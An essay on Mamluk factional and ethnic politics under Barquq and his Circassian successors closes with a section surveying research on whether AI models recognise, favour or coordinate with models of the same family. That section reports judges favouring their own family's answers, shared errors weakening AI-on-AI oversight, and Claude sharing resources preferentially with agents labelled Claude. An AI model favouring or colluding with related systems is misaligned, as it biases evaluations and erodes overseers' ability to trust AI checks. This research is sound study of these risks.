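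The figure of about a hundred Turkish amirs under Barquq's sultanate has the same gap, because Levanoni gives no total. *Prosopographie* (Onimus 2013), a volume of a doctoral thesis, lists every amir Onimus found in the sources as active between 1382 and 1412, with each man's offices, battles and imprisonments. To get a total for Barquq's reign from this list, one would have to remove the men who became amirs only after his death in 1399 and the chiefs of the Arab tribes, whom Onimus left out of the count in his later book. The Turkish share would still be unknown, because the sources seldom mention an amir's origin. Onimus gives an origin for only one of the first sixteen men in the list, a Turk, so any count of known Turks or known Circassians is a minimum.

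Levanoni's count of a hundred Turks is still significant because she finds that a great many of them held the rank of amir of a hundred. Egypt nominally had only 24 such posts at a time, with others in Syria, so Turks must have held a fair number of them, even in a violent period when posts changed hands often. But she doesn't say when these men served. If most of them held office before the revolt of 1389 and few did afterwards, her count would fit a steady replacement of Turks by Circassians.

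Al-Maqrizi makes this milder charge in his obituary of Barquq, saying that the sultan advanced Circassians over Turks. Massoud notes that the obituary runs to more than four pages and is mostly praise, with only a handful of criticisms. This makes the charge harder to dismiss than the story of the plot.

Levanoni replies that Barquq had to buy what the dealers brought. She cites al-Maqrizi's report that Edigu, who ruled the Golden Horde through puppet khans, had forbidden the sale of its children, so that few Turks reached Egypt while the markets were full of Circassians. But Edigu became the Horde's real ruler only in the later 1390s, so his ban can't explain what Barquq bought in the 1380s. The fall in the Tatar share at Genoa is better evidence for her point.

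### Turk or kinsman?

All these counts depend on each amir's origin being labelled correctly, and the labels can be uncertain. Chroniclers disagreed even about Inal al-Yusufi, who rose to command the army. Ibn al-Furat took him for a Turk, and Ibn Khaldun took him for a Circassian kinsman of Barquq.

Levanoni prefers Ibn Khaldun partly because Ibn al-Furat admitted that he depended on historians who were close to the great men. Arslan points out that Ibn al-Furat made this admission when reporting, in connection with the events of 1389, that two particular amirs were related. Arslan thinks Levanoni stretches the remark when she uses it to rank Ibn al-Furat's testimony below Ibn Khaldun's. The objection seems fair, since ordinary Cairenes could know which people an amir came from.

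Ibn Khaldun may also have been inclined to see kinship, because he held that states rise and fall with group solidarity, which he thought grew mainly out of common descent. His informant, Altunbugha al-Jubani, was a former khushdash of both Inal and Barquq, and could have used a word such as "brother" or "relative" for a member of the same household. Nobody can now settle which account is right.

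The counts are small enough for such doubts to matter. Five known Turks out of sixteen is 31%, but if two of the sixteen are mislabeled, the true share could be as low as 19% or as high as 44%. This range does not account for the men whose origin no source gives.

### The revolt of 1389

A second test came seven years after Barquq took the throne. Yalbugha al-Nasiri, whom Barquq had freed in 1380, was by then governor of Aleppo. Early in 1389 he rebelled and joined Mintash, the governor of Malatya in eastern Anatolia, who was already in revolt. Men whom Barquq had banished to Tripoli seized that city for the rebels in February. In April the rebels defeated the sultan's army near Damascus, and by early June they held Cairo. They put Hajji, the last Qalawunid, back on the throne and imprisoned Barquq in Karak.

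The winners then fell out. By September Mintash had overthrown Yalbugha al-Nasiri and imprisoned him. Barquq got out of Karak with the townspeople's help, besieged Damascus, and defeated Mintash at Shaqhab, south of the city, in January 1390. He was back in Cairo as sultan the next month. Mintash fought on in Syria until 1393.

Modern accounts usually count both rebel leaders as Turks, so this revolt is the best candidate for a war of Turks against Circassians. It also shows how much al-Maqrizi exaggerated when he wrote that the Turks were finished in 1380, since one of the men Barquq had jailed that year governed Egypt in the summer of 1389.

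But the leaders' careers provide other reasons for the war. Yalbugha al-Nasiri had lost an office to Barquq and Baraka in 1377, and Barquq had kept him in prison longer than most of Baraka's party in 1380. Historians usually place both Yalbugha al-Nasiri and Barquq in the household of the older Yalbugha, so the two main opponents in the spring of 1389 were probably khushdashes. Mintash is usually counted among the Ashrafiyya, the mamluks of Sultan al-Ashraf Sha'ban, whom Barquq's companions had helped to overthrow. Sha'ban's mamluks could therefore fight in 1389 for his son and heir, Hajji, and against people who had gained from Sha'ban's death in 1377.

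Onimus records which side ordinary amirs took, where the sources allow. Eight of his first sixteen entries relate to this war. An amir's byname gives a clue to his household. Al-Ashrafi normally means a former mamluk of Sha'ban, and al-Shaykhuni a former mamluk of Shaykhu, an earlier amir.

| Amir | Household | Conduct in 1389–1390 |
|---|---|---|
| Aqbay Taz | Barquq's | Fought for Barquq and shared his prison at Karak |
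| Aqbugha al-Utrush | Barquq's, by his byname | Led Barquq's mamluks in Aleppo |
| Aqbugha al-Fil | Barquq's | Took a post from Yalbugha al-Nasiri, then fought for Mintash |
| Aqbay al-Ashrafi | Sha'ban's, by his byname | Fought for Mintash |
| Aqbugha al-Ashrafi | Sha'ban's, by his byname | Supported Mintash against Yalbugha al-Nasiri |
| Aqbugha Buri | Shaykhu's, by his byname | Probably supported Barquq |
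| Aqbugha Faraj Allah | Unknown | Fought for Yalbugha al-Nasiri against Barquq, then for Barquq against Mintash |
| Aqbugha al-Dhabbah | Uncertain | Supported Mintash against Barquq |

Household membership predicts allegiance fairly well here. Two of Barquq's three mamluks stayed with him, and both of Sha'ban's men supported Mintash. Barquq's third mamluk, Aqbugha al-Fil, accepted a governorship in the Nile delta from the man who had deposed Barquq, fought against Barquq at Shaqhab, and died in 1398 after joining another revolt against him. After Mintash turned on Yalbugha al-Nasiri, Aqbugha Faraj Allah joined Barquq, whom he had just helped to depose. He was captured fighting for Barquq outside Damascus, and Mintash had him killed in the citadel there.

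The effect of origin can hardly be tested, because Aqbugha al-Dhabbah is the only man in the table whom Onimus can identify as a Turk. He did fight on the side one would expect, and Barquq's men arrested him in 1391 and executed him. But the label "Turk" comes from Ibn al-Furat, whose account of Inal Levanoni distrusts. Aqbugha's byname, al-Bajasi, also looks like that of Aytmish, the loyal follower whom Barquq had refused to hand over to Baraka. If the two came from the same household, that bond didn't keep them on the same side.

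Eight men at the start of an alphabetical list are a tiny sample, and rewards could explain some of the pattern. Mintash made Aqbugha al-Ashrafi an amir of ten in September 1389, so Aqbugha may have supported him for the promotion. Reading all of Onimus's entries could give much better evidence on households, but the sources' lack of information on origin would remain a problem.

Neither side kept to its own people, or even to mamluks. Mintash relied on Turcomans from the Anatolian border and on the Arab chief Nu'ayr. In 1383, while serving Barquq, Yalbugha al-Nasiri had attacked Nu'ayr, looted his camp and carried off the women. Nu'ayr nevertheless ended up on the rebel side, since Barquq's government had also removed him as chief of the Syrian Arabs. Al-Maqrizi thought that Barquq had made enemies of the Turcomans as well. He reports that in 1379 Syrian troops plundered Turcomans who had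 come with gifts to ask for peace, and that other Turcomans then ambushed and destroyed the army. The border peoples had their own quarrels with Barquq, which need not have had anything to do with his being Circassian.

Barquq owed his escape to the people of Karak. He had long courted the common people of Cairo, and al-Maqrizi compares them to a swarm of locusts around him during Inal's revolt. In Damascus, however, the crowd fought against him in the streets near a mosque. The same crowd later persuaded Mintash's men to remove Aqbugha Faraj Allah's chains, though not to release him from the citadel.

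The rebels also sought the support of religious scholars, who issued a legal opinion permitting war on Barquq after he had left Karak. According to Ibn Taghribirdi, Barquq later put some of these scholars to death and banished or degraded others. Al-Maqrizi says only that the sultan disliked the scholars afterwards but went on honouring them, although one would expect him to dwell on such punishments.

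Barquq dealt with Yalbugha al-Nasiri as practically as he had dealt with Baraka's amirs. He released him from prison, sent him to fight Mintash in Syria, and had him killed in 1391. Al-Maqrizi's remark about Barquq's patience dates from the same year.

### Solidarity, patronage or supply

Historians weigh these events differently, mainly because they disagree about what held mamluks together. Ayalon gives most weight to ethnic origin among the Circassians, and Yosef does so for mamluks as a whole. On this view, a Circassian sultan would buy, trust and promote Circassians, and their resentment towards men who had treated them as inferiors would give them a motive to seek power. The obituary of Barquq fits this view well, as do the favours that Sultan Hajji's agent had shown to Circassians in 1347. The struggles of 1379 to 1382 fit it badly, because Barquq preferred Baraka to Inal, who may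 have been his kinsman, and then shared out posts among Baraka's Turks.

Van Steenbergen's work on patronage more easily explains those years, and the amirs of 1389 who went to whoever could employ them. His inclusive reading of "Rule of the Turks" in *Nomen est omen* also weakens the argument from names, because a Circassian could have joined such an elite without the Circassians driving out another people. Patronage explains less well why the new clients were so often Circassians, since a patron can reward anyone.

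In *Maîtres du jeu*, a book on power and political violence under Barquq and his son, Onimus (2019) argues that if there was a break in 1382, it was not so much an ethnic one. His list of amirs fits this view, because it shows households and changes of side during the revolt much more clearly than ethnic groups.

Levanoni explains the change through both factional politics and the supply of slaves. In her account, Barquq tried to make himself the leader of a broad group of mamluks of different origins, and the slave markets then filled his barracks with Circassians. Her chapter ends with two open questions. Was ethnic rivalry important in itself, or did it hide conflicts between groups formed out of personal interest? Did Barquq's accession cause the change in the army, or did a gradual rise in the number of Circassians bring him to power?

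The answer to her second question is probably that Circassian recruitment and Barquq's rise helped each other, at different times. Yalbugha's purchases in the 1360s brought Barquq and other Circassians to Cairo, and without those purchases Barquq would have had fewer allies. But we can explain his victory from the record of 1377 to 1382 without assuming a Circassian majority, or even a Circassian party. The army changed more after he became sultan and had a sultan's money to spend on mamluks.

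On her first question, the evidence leans towards interest, at least for the fighting. Most of the men whose choices we can follow had a master, an employer or an old grievance that explains their conduct just as well as their origin does. Ethnic prejudice and preference show more clearly in whom Barquq later recruited and promoted than in who fought beside him.

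## Did Circassian rule end the factions?

Barquq died in June 1399, and by November his followers were fighting one another. His son Faraj was about ten. Aytmish, the amir whom Barquq had refused to hand over to Baraka, commanded the army and governed for the boy until a party led by Faraj's tutor, Yashbak al-Sha'bani, drove him out. For the next dozen years Yashbak, Shaykh, Jakam and other former mamluks of Barquq rebelled against Faraj and fought each other, often from bases in Syria. Jakam proclaimed himself sultan in Aleppo. In 1412 the rebels captured and killed Faraj, and Shaykh took the throne. Most of these men were Circassians and nearly all were khushdashes, but neither tie kept them together.

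Factions lasted as long as the sultanate did, and a dead sultan's mamluks usually formed one. By the 1460s the two strongest were the Ashrafiyya, whom al-Ashraf Barsbay had bought, and the Zahiriyya of al-Zahir Jaqmaq. Voltaire asked what use it was to tell the public that one barbarian had succeeded another. *Factions in medieval Egypt* (2011) calls this an awkward question for anyone studying the fifteenth-century sultanate, but argues that historians must still tackle the role of factions in its succession crises. Levanoni, in an article on promotions and rebellions that Sievert (2014) draws on, suggests that factions did not work mechanically, because ties varied in strength and individuals made their own choices.

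The table covers the ten former mamluks who became sultan between 1382 and 1496. The column on relatives is based on Yosef. The sultan named Tatar was a Circassian.

| Sultan | Household he came from | Relatives he brought to Egypt | Son who succeeded him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barquq, 1382–1399 | Yalbugha's | Many | Faraj, about 10; until 1412, with a short break |
| Shaykh, 1412–1421 | Barquq's | None | Ahmad, under 2; less than a year |
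| Tatar, 1421 | Barquq's | None | Muhammad, about 10; four months |
| Barsbay, 1422–1438 | Barquq's | Many | Yusuf, 14; three months |
| Jaqmaq, 1438–1453 | Barquq's | A sister | Uthman, about 18; six weeks |
| Inal, 1453–1461 | Barquq's | None | Ahmad, about 30; four months |
| Khushqadam, 1461–1467 | Shaykh's | None | None |
| Yalbay, 1467 | Shaykh's | None | None |
| Timurbugha, 1467–1468 | Jaqmaq's | None | None |
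| Qaytbay, 1468–1496 | Barsbay's | Many | Muhammad, 14; two years |

### Two sultans who were not Circassian

Circassians nearly monopolised the throne. Not counting a caliph whom the amirs enthroned for a few months in 1412, 23 men ruled from Barquq's accession to the Ottoman conquest. Eight were sons of sultans and fifteen had been mamluks. Historians usually count thirteen of the mamluks as Circassians and the other two, Khushqadam and Timurbugha, as Rumis.

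The amirs below them are much harder to count, because biographers often left out a man's origin. Some outsiders did very well. Taghribirdi, a Rumi whom Barquq bought at about the time he became sultan, rose to command the army under Faraj and later governed Damascus. He was the brother, or at least a relative, of Faraj's mother Shirin. Others made careers away from the battlefield, such as another Taghri Birdi, probably a Spaniard, who served as chief interpreter and envoy to Venice in the late fifteenth century (Yosef 2019). Nearly every European traveller of those decades mentioned him.

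Khushqadam became sultan because of a quarrel between two largely Circassian parties. In June 1461 the Ashrafiyya and the Zahiriyya together deposed Inal's son Ahmad. The Ashrafiyya wanted to replace him with Janim, the governor of Damascus, but Janim was in Syria. In the usual account, the amirs then accepted Khushqadam as a stopgap because they expected to remove him easily. He was not a Circassian, and he had few khushdashes left, since his master Shaykh had died forty years earlier. They were wrong, as the amirs of 1250 had been about Aybak. Khushqadam kept Janim away from Cairo, played the two parties off against each other, bought mamluks of his own and died in office six years later.

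Timurbugha had a stronger household behind him but did much worse. After Khushqadam's death the amirs enthroned Yalbay, a Circassian, and deposed him within two months. Timurbugha followed, and Khushqadam's former mamluks turned on him almost as quickly. Their leader, Khayrbak, claimed the throne for one night before Qaytbay took it. Qaytbay, who like Timurbugha had served Jaqmaq, let him retire in comfort to the port of Damietta.

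Khushqadam and Timurbugha had both commanded the army before they became sultan, as Barquq and Qaytbay had. That office gave an outsider a claim that Circassian rivals could accept when they could not agree on one of their own. Non-Circassian birth may have helped Khushqadam by making him look harmless. It probably did not cause Timurbugha's fall, because the Circassian Yalbay had lasted no longer. Two men are too few to show how much their origin handicapped them, but the preference for a Circassian was clearly not a rule.

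### Why sons lost and khushdashes gained

Yosef argues that inheritance weakened after 1382 while ties among mamluks grew stronger. A sultan's son had to be fit to rule, and contemporaries judged fitness mainly by age. Before 1382, mamluks who wanted to push a sultan's son aside tended to claim that only they could wage holy war. Under the Circassians, when the state was more often at peace and the heirs were usually children, mamluks pointed to their greater age instead.

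Yosef attributes the heirs' youth to late fatherhood and plague. Qaytbay, for example, was past sixty when his son Muhammad was born. As rank passed to mamluks instead of sons, writers began to use family terms for mamluks, a usage Yosef finds only in this period.

The table partly supports him. Five of the seven sons were fourteen or younger, and four of those five lost the throne within about two years. But Uthman was about eighteen and lasted six weeks, and Inal's son Ahmad, a grown man who had held high command under his father, lasted four months. Faraj, enthroned at ten, lasted longest. By the 1450s amirs had deposed so many sons that they may have come to expect it, whatever the heir's age. Late fatherhood and plague therefore seem to explain how the custom weakened better than they explain why adult heirs could not revive it. The amirs kept enthroning sultans' sons, though, which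 suggests they still thought a son had some claim.

Marriage partly made up for the weakness of sons. In Yosef's account, most amirs who became sultan were related to earlier sultans by blood or marriage. Under the Circassians, an amir who married a sultan's daughter became a full member of the royal family. His sons could use a royal title, *sidi*, and the family often buried him and his sons in the sultan's mausoleum. Taghribirdi's family had wide ties of this kind. Shaykh married a daughter of Shirin, and a son of Jaqmaq married Taghribirdi's granddaughter.

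### Who could send for his family

Marriage also determined which amirs could bring their relatives to Egypt, as it had under the Qalawunids. After 1382, though, sultans mostly brought their own relatives, and few amirs could bring theirs. Yosef names Inal al-Yusufi, Taghribirdi and Yashbak al-Faqih as the three most prominent exceptions, and each had a marriage tie to the family of Barquq or Shaykh. Since Inal died in 1391, his tie was probably with Barquq's family, which may be why Ibn Khaldun called him a relative of Barquq.

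Ayalon called the second half of the Circassian period a time of rule by brothers-in-law and relatives. Yosef thinks this is misleading. Sultans' relatives stand out more after 1382 partly because most sultans were now former mamluks with families abroad, while the Qalawunids had been born in Egypt. Even so, only Barquq, Barsbay and Qaytbay brought many relatives to Egypt. Khushqadam and Timurbugha, who were not Circassian, brought none, but neither did the Circassians Shaykh, Tatar, Inal and Yalbay. The three who brought many also had the longest reigns in the table, so length of rule may have mattered more than origin. It can't explain everything, because Barquq sent for his family before he became sultan, and Jaqmaq, who reigned for fifteen years, brought only a sister.

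Many Circassians had no need to send for their families, because dealers had already brought their relatives to Egypt. Barquq bought Inal, the future sultan, and his elder brother Tukh. He also bought Jarkas before he bought Jarkas's brother Jaqmaq. The sources mention Qaytbay's relatives in unprecedented numbers, and many of them had come to Egypt as slaves before his reign. A khushdash could therefore also be a brother or cousin, so for some Circassians the household and the family overlapped as they rarely had for earlier mamluks.

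When Barquq's father reached Egypt in 1380, Barquq chose to hold their reunion ceremony at al-'Ikrisha, which one of his confidants identified as the place where the Joseph of scripture had met his father, Jacob. Barquq also endowed the tomb of Joseph's brothers. Joseph had risen from slavery in Egypt to govern it, but Yosef finds that mamluk writers mostly stressed his reunion with his family.

### Noble and less noble Circassians

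By the early sixteenth century, the court was using the story of Joseph on behalf of the Circassians as a people. Mauder studied two books that record Sultan al-Ghawri's learned gatherings, which took place in the citadel several nights a week. One, by a scholar named al-Husayni, describes sessions from March to December 1505. The other, an anonymous history of the world that ends with al-Ghawri's life, dates from 1515. Both authors depended on the sultan's patronage. The books overlap in many places, but neither seems to copy the other, so Mauder thinks they draw at least partly on what people said at the gatherings.

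The three origin stories in these books run as follows:

- **Joseph's brothers.** Four of them fled north, ashamed of what they had done to him. The anonymous author derives *Jarkas*, "Circassian", from Persian words for "four persons". Because Joseph once governed Egypt, his brothers' descendants now rule it by inheritance.
- **The Ghassan, a noble Arab dynasty.** One of its leaders, Kas, became a Muslim and then injured a man who had trodden on his robe beside the Ka'ba in Mecca. To escape punishment he fled to the Byzantine emperor, who gave him land in the north. *Sara Kas*, "Kas left", became *Jarkas*.
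- **Isaac, the son of Abraham.** Al-Husayni mentions this descent while arguing that al-Ghawri was qualified to be caliph.

The Ghassan story gave the Circassians a noble Arab ancestor, but one who had abandoned Islam. The anonymous author rejects it because Arabic does not turn an *s* into a *j* in this way, Circassians do not look like Arabs, they sell one another, and no Ghassanid ever ruled Egypt. Mauder concludes that the court preferred the descent from Joseph's brothers, and that historians can no longer suppose al-Ghawri believed the Ghassan story. That goes a little too far, because in al-Husayni's book the sultan tells the story himself in 1505. He may have changed his mind over the next ten years, or his client may have found him a more useful ancestor.

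The anonymous author also ranks Circassians against each other. He describes al-Ghawri's soul as a bird that flew down from heaven and chose where to be born. It picked the Qabarda (Kabardians), whom he calls "the Quraysh among the Circassians" after the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, and within them the noble Bayaziriyya clan. It avoided the royal house because Circassian kings do not rule Egypt, and the common people because they were base. This tactfully explained the awkward fact that al-Ghawri was not of Circassian royal descent, though some other members of the Mamluk elite were.

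In another story a Circassian king visits al-Ghawri's father, and the ten-year-old al-Ghawri has to wrestle the king's nephew. He is stronger but lets the prince throw him. His delighted father tells him he has honoured the family. Mauder identifies the king as Minbolat, who was competing to succeed his father in 1454 and 1455. Al-Ghawri was born in 1444 or 1445, so the dates fit. A writer who knew about Minbolat could still have invented the meeting, but he evidently expected his readers to understand why a noble should lose to a prince.

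Mauder concludes that a man's tribe and clan mattered as well as his being Circassian. Circassians in Cairo could have kept track of these ties, since a commentary on Interiano's *The Life and Country of the Zikhs, Called Circassians. A Remarkable Account* finds that mamluks often visited their homeland during Qaytbay's reign. But the two books are better evidence for what pleased a sultan than for how anyone became one. *The Position and Power of Sultans, Amir During the Circassian Mamluk Period* treats al-Ghawri's accession as one of the best examples of amirs choosing the ruler. If men of royal birth were available and the amirs chose a lesser noble, rank in the Caucasus did not decide who became sultan. Mauder does not show that amirs formed parties by clan, and checking this would require chronicles that identified many more men's clans.

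### Did competition move inside the winning group?

This history suggests that, in general, once one group defeats its rivals, its members compete along divisions of their own. The Circassian period supports part of this pattern. Circassians fought one another under Faraj and again in the 1460s, even though no Turkish party was left that could threaten them.

The evidence that competition moved from ethnic groups to households is much weaker. Qalawun's mamluks had deposed one another between 1293 and 1310, and Yalbugha's had done the same before 1382, when Turks were still numerous. Even then, origin had seldom decided who took which side. The household rivalries of the fifteenth century therefore continued an old pattern rather than replacing an ethnic one. Rivals were now more often of the same origin, but that would have happened anyway once most mamluks were Circassians.

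Clan rank is more likely to be a division that became important only after the Turks had lost. It features prominently in the books from al-Ghawri's court, more than a century after Barquq's accession. But Kabardian society at home was already strictly ranked by birth, so the mamluks probably brought these distinctions with them, and Circassians may have cared about them in the barracks of the 1360s without any chronicler noticing. Khushqadam's election also fits the pattern badly, because a quarrel among Circassians gave the throne to a man who was not Circassian.

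Faraj's reign offers the best chance of a proper test, and Onimus's list of amirs covers it. A historian could use the list to check whether, after 1399, men who had shared a master stayed together more often than Yalbugha's men had in the 1370s.

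## Do AI systems recognise and favour systems of the same origin?

Chroniclers could note a mamluk's origin even when it didn't affect whose side he took. Research on AI systems should likewise distinguish between recognising a system from the same source, treating it better than others, and joining forces with it, because evidence that a system does one of these things doesn't show that it does the others. Researchers have studied recognition and preference far more than joint action.

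Nearly all the systems researchers have tested are large language models. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People call a model an agent when it works through a task with software tools and little supervision. Well-known models include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Some models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, are "open-weight", which means anyone can download the numbers the model has learned (its weights or parameters).

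### Five kinds of shared origin

Two models can have any of these in common:

- Architecture, the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. Two models with the same architecture can have learned entirely different things.
- A base model, which results from the first, general stage of training. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct share one, because Alibaba made the Instruct version by training the other further.
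- Data, the text from which the models learned. Rival companies' models overlap here, since much of the text comes from the public web.
- Later training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others and shapes a model's manner and conduct.
- A developer, the organisation that makes all these choices. One developer may build several models that don't share a base model.

Most experiments compare families, the series of models that a developer releases under one name. Models in a family have the same developer, usually share much of their data and later training, and sometimes share a base model. An experiment that finds an effect of family therefore can't show which kind of shared origin caused it. Some researchers also write "architecture" when they mean family. To isolate the effect of architecture, they would have to train models with different architectures on the same data and in the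 same way.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, blurs these categories further. The student picks up some of the teacher's habits, so a model built on one company's base model can answer like another company's product. The same thing can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the web, which now contains a great deal of text written by AI models.

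A student model may even acquire habits that nobody can see in the teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers alone sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The experiment worked with several GPT models and a small Qwen model, and another group repeated it with a small Gemma model. The 2026 title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, hidden transfer may matter less when developers retrain the whole model. Its relevance to origin also depends on whether teacher and student must start from the same base model. If they must, hidden traits would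 spread only among closely related models. Otherwise, distillation could carry them from one company's models to another's.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), define self-recognition as a model's ability to distinguish its own outputs from texts by people or other models, and self-preference as a model's favouring of its own outputs. They note that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. According to a summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, that special training made them very good at it, and that this ability was correlated with self-preference.

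However, a later study, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models it tested. It used "security questions" that the models generated themselves, an idea borrowed from identity checks. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they judged best, and they largely agreed about which models gave the best answers.

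*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports a similar failure. It tested whether ten models could tell if they had written a given text, and which model had written it. Only four ever named themselves, and their accuracy was rarely better than chance. Their guesses leaned heavily towards GPT and Claude, which they seemed to regard as the best models and therefore the likely source of good writing. This habit could easily be mistaken for self-recognition, because a GPT model that credits all good prose to GPT will often be right about its own prose without recognising it.

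A further study by Laine and colleagues, which the introspection paper also summarises, found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance. These tests used different prompts, and all used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

A model's predictions can also reflect whether a text came from its own family, even if the model cannot identify the author. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that language models assign to text to measure how predictable one agent's messages were to another agent's model. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, by at most 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). This difference followed the agents' true families even when the researchers had given them false family names,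 but the agents' choices followed the false names.

### Does a model rate its own writing more highly?

A good test needs to separate a model's preference for its own writing from a preference for good writing, or for AI writing in general. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) began a series of experiments whose final version, published in 2025, allows this. Five models each described 109 consumer products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five then chose between each model's description and one written by a person, without being told who had written which.

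Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices. For every pairing of a writer and a chooser, the analysis treats the share of choices that went to the model's text as a sum:

share = overall average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ

The last term, γ (gamma), applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. It measures how much a model favours its own writing after allowing for how attractive that writing is to all the models and how much it favours AI writing in general.

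The estimate of γ was +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and +5.4 for films. The combined estimate was +1.9, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.6. Žatuchin also relabelled which chooser counted as the writer's own model in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a combined estimate at least as large. The writer's own model chose the texts at the highest rate in only four of the fifteen sets, compared with about three expected by chance.

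A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of three points or less might not have. The five models are also old, since the newest came out in 2024. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models have the same preferences. But the calculations use the original researchers' public counts, so others can check them.

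The experiment provides very little evidence about models from the same developer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only such pair, and they chose each other's texts about two points less often than the sum predicts.

Family effects are clearer in studies where models grade answers. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, included in Žatuchin's survey of this work, judges from four open-weight families gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points more, although no judge scored its own output. Philipp and colleagues had nine models judge medical answers, with doctors' judgements for comparison, and found advantages of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma. But when Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the previously reported cases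 of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test.

Style probably explains much of what remains. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, and Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to more predictable text, whoever had written it. A judge that rewards familiar text will favour related models without recognising them. It should also favour an unrelated model that learned the same style through distillation, so this preference is a poor way to tell one developer's models from another's.

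### Do models of one origin share errors and traits?

Shared errors matter because developers use one model to check another's work, and a model will tend to miss mistakes it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this concern.

Models from rival companies are much alike, though one would expect closely related models to share the most errors. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found remarkable similarities across companies in models' errors, creative output, strategic decisions and weakness to inputs designed to make them misbehave. Žatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues on which web pages Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer to draw on. The three shared 79% to 84% of the rules that described their preferences, and only 1% to 8% were specific to one of them. Overlapping training data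 is an obvious explanation, and distillation may contribute.

Knowing that they are similar can affect how models deal with each other. Kundu and colleagues tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who expects the other to reason the same way can argue for cooperating, because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound.

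The researchers told nine models that their opponent was similar to them by some percentage from 0 to 100. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, switched to cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten games, and never at 100%. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each setting had only ten games, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

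The models that cooperated mostly argued in their written reasoning that doing so would serve their own interests, and seldom mentioned the good of both players. They seem to have been predicting the opponent's behaviour rather than favouring a relative. A study by Za and colleagues, which Kundu and colleagues cite, found that cooperation depended on whether models expected to share reasoning with the other player, not on whether it was the same model. The predictions may also have been careless, since Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

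### What changes when a model knows the other's name?

Deployed models often don't have to guess another model's origin from its writing, because its name appears in their instructions or at the top of a message. Experiments with text labelled with a model's name have produced much larger effects than experiments with unlabelled text.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven working situations. In each, one model could help or protect another at some loss or trouble to itself, for example by comforting a subordinate agent after hostile comments or by giving up its place in a queue for computing time. Every model took both roles. Claude and Gemini treated their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the situations, the gap between the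 treatment of own family and others reached 13 percentage points.

The researchers then gave Claude false information about which model the other agent was. In a task about sharing resources, Claude gave resources to a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, and to a Claude model labelled as GPT 15% of the time. The label clearly affected Claude's decisions, but the researchers detected no effect from the agent's actual identity. Claude usually cited efficiency when it shared with a supposed Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused a supposed GPT. It rated the two as equally capable, so a belief that Claude would make better use of the resources doesn't seem to explain the difference.

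All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, two of them through its fellowship programme, so they were partly testing their own company's product, although this finding is unfavourable to it. The preference was also less consistent than a general loyalty to family should be. Claude's appeared in five of the seven situations, but in one of these it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini's came mainly from the two situations in which Claude showed almost none.

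*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) examines whose opinion a model follows. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other supposed participants, who had all chosen the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned their own judgement and adopted the wrong answer.

| Label on the seven others | Adopted the wrong answer |
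|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Model's own family | 16.4% |
| GPT, a different family | 6.9% |
| Model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Human participants | 11.8% |

The rise for a model's own family is not statistically significant, although ten of the twelve models showed one. The fall for GPT is significant. GPT was always the other family, so part of the fall could reflect something models have learned about GPT. That can't be the main explanation, because the colour groups were meaningless and a label from the other colour group lowered the figure even further. The differences mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

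Del Giudice and colleagues come closest to testing joint action. They had groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five open-weight model families, exchange messages and vote. In one game the agents had to agree on a leader, and in the other they had to agree each round on which agent to remove. No agent gained anything from helping its own family. They looked for clusters of agents that contacted and agreed with one another, then scored how well these clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

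| What the agents saw | Leader game | Removal game |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
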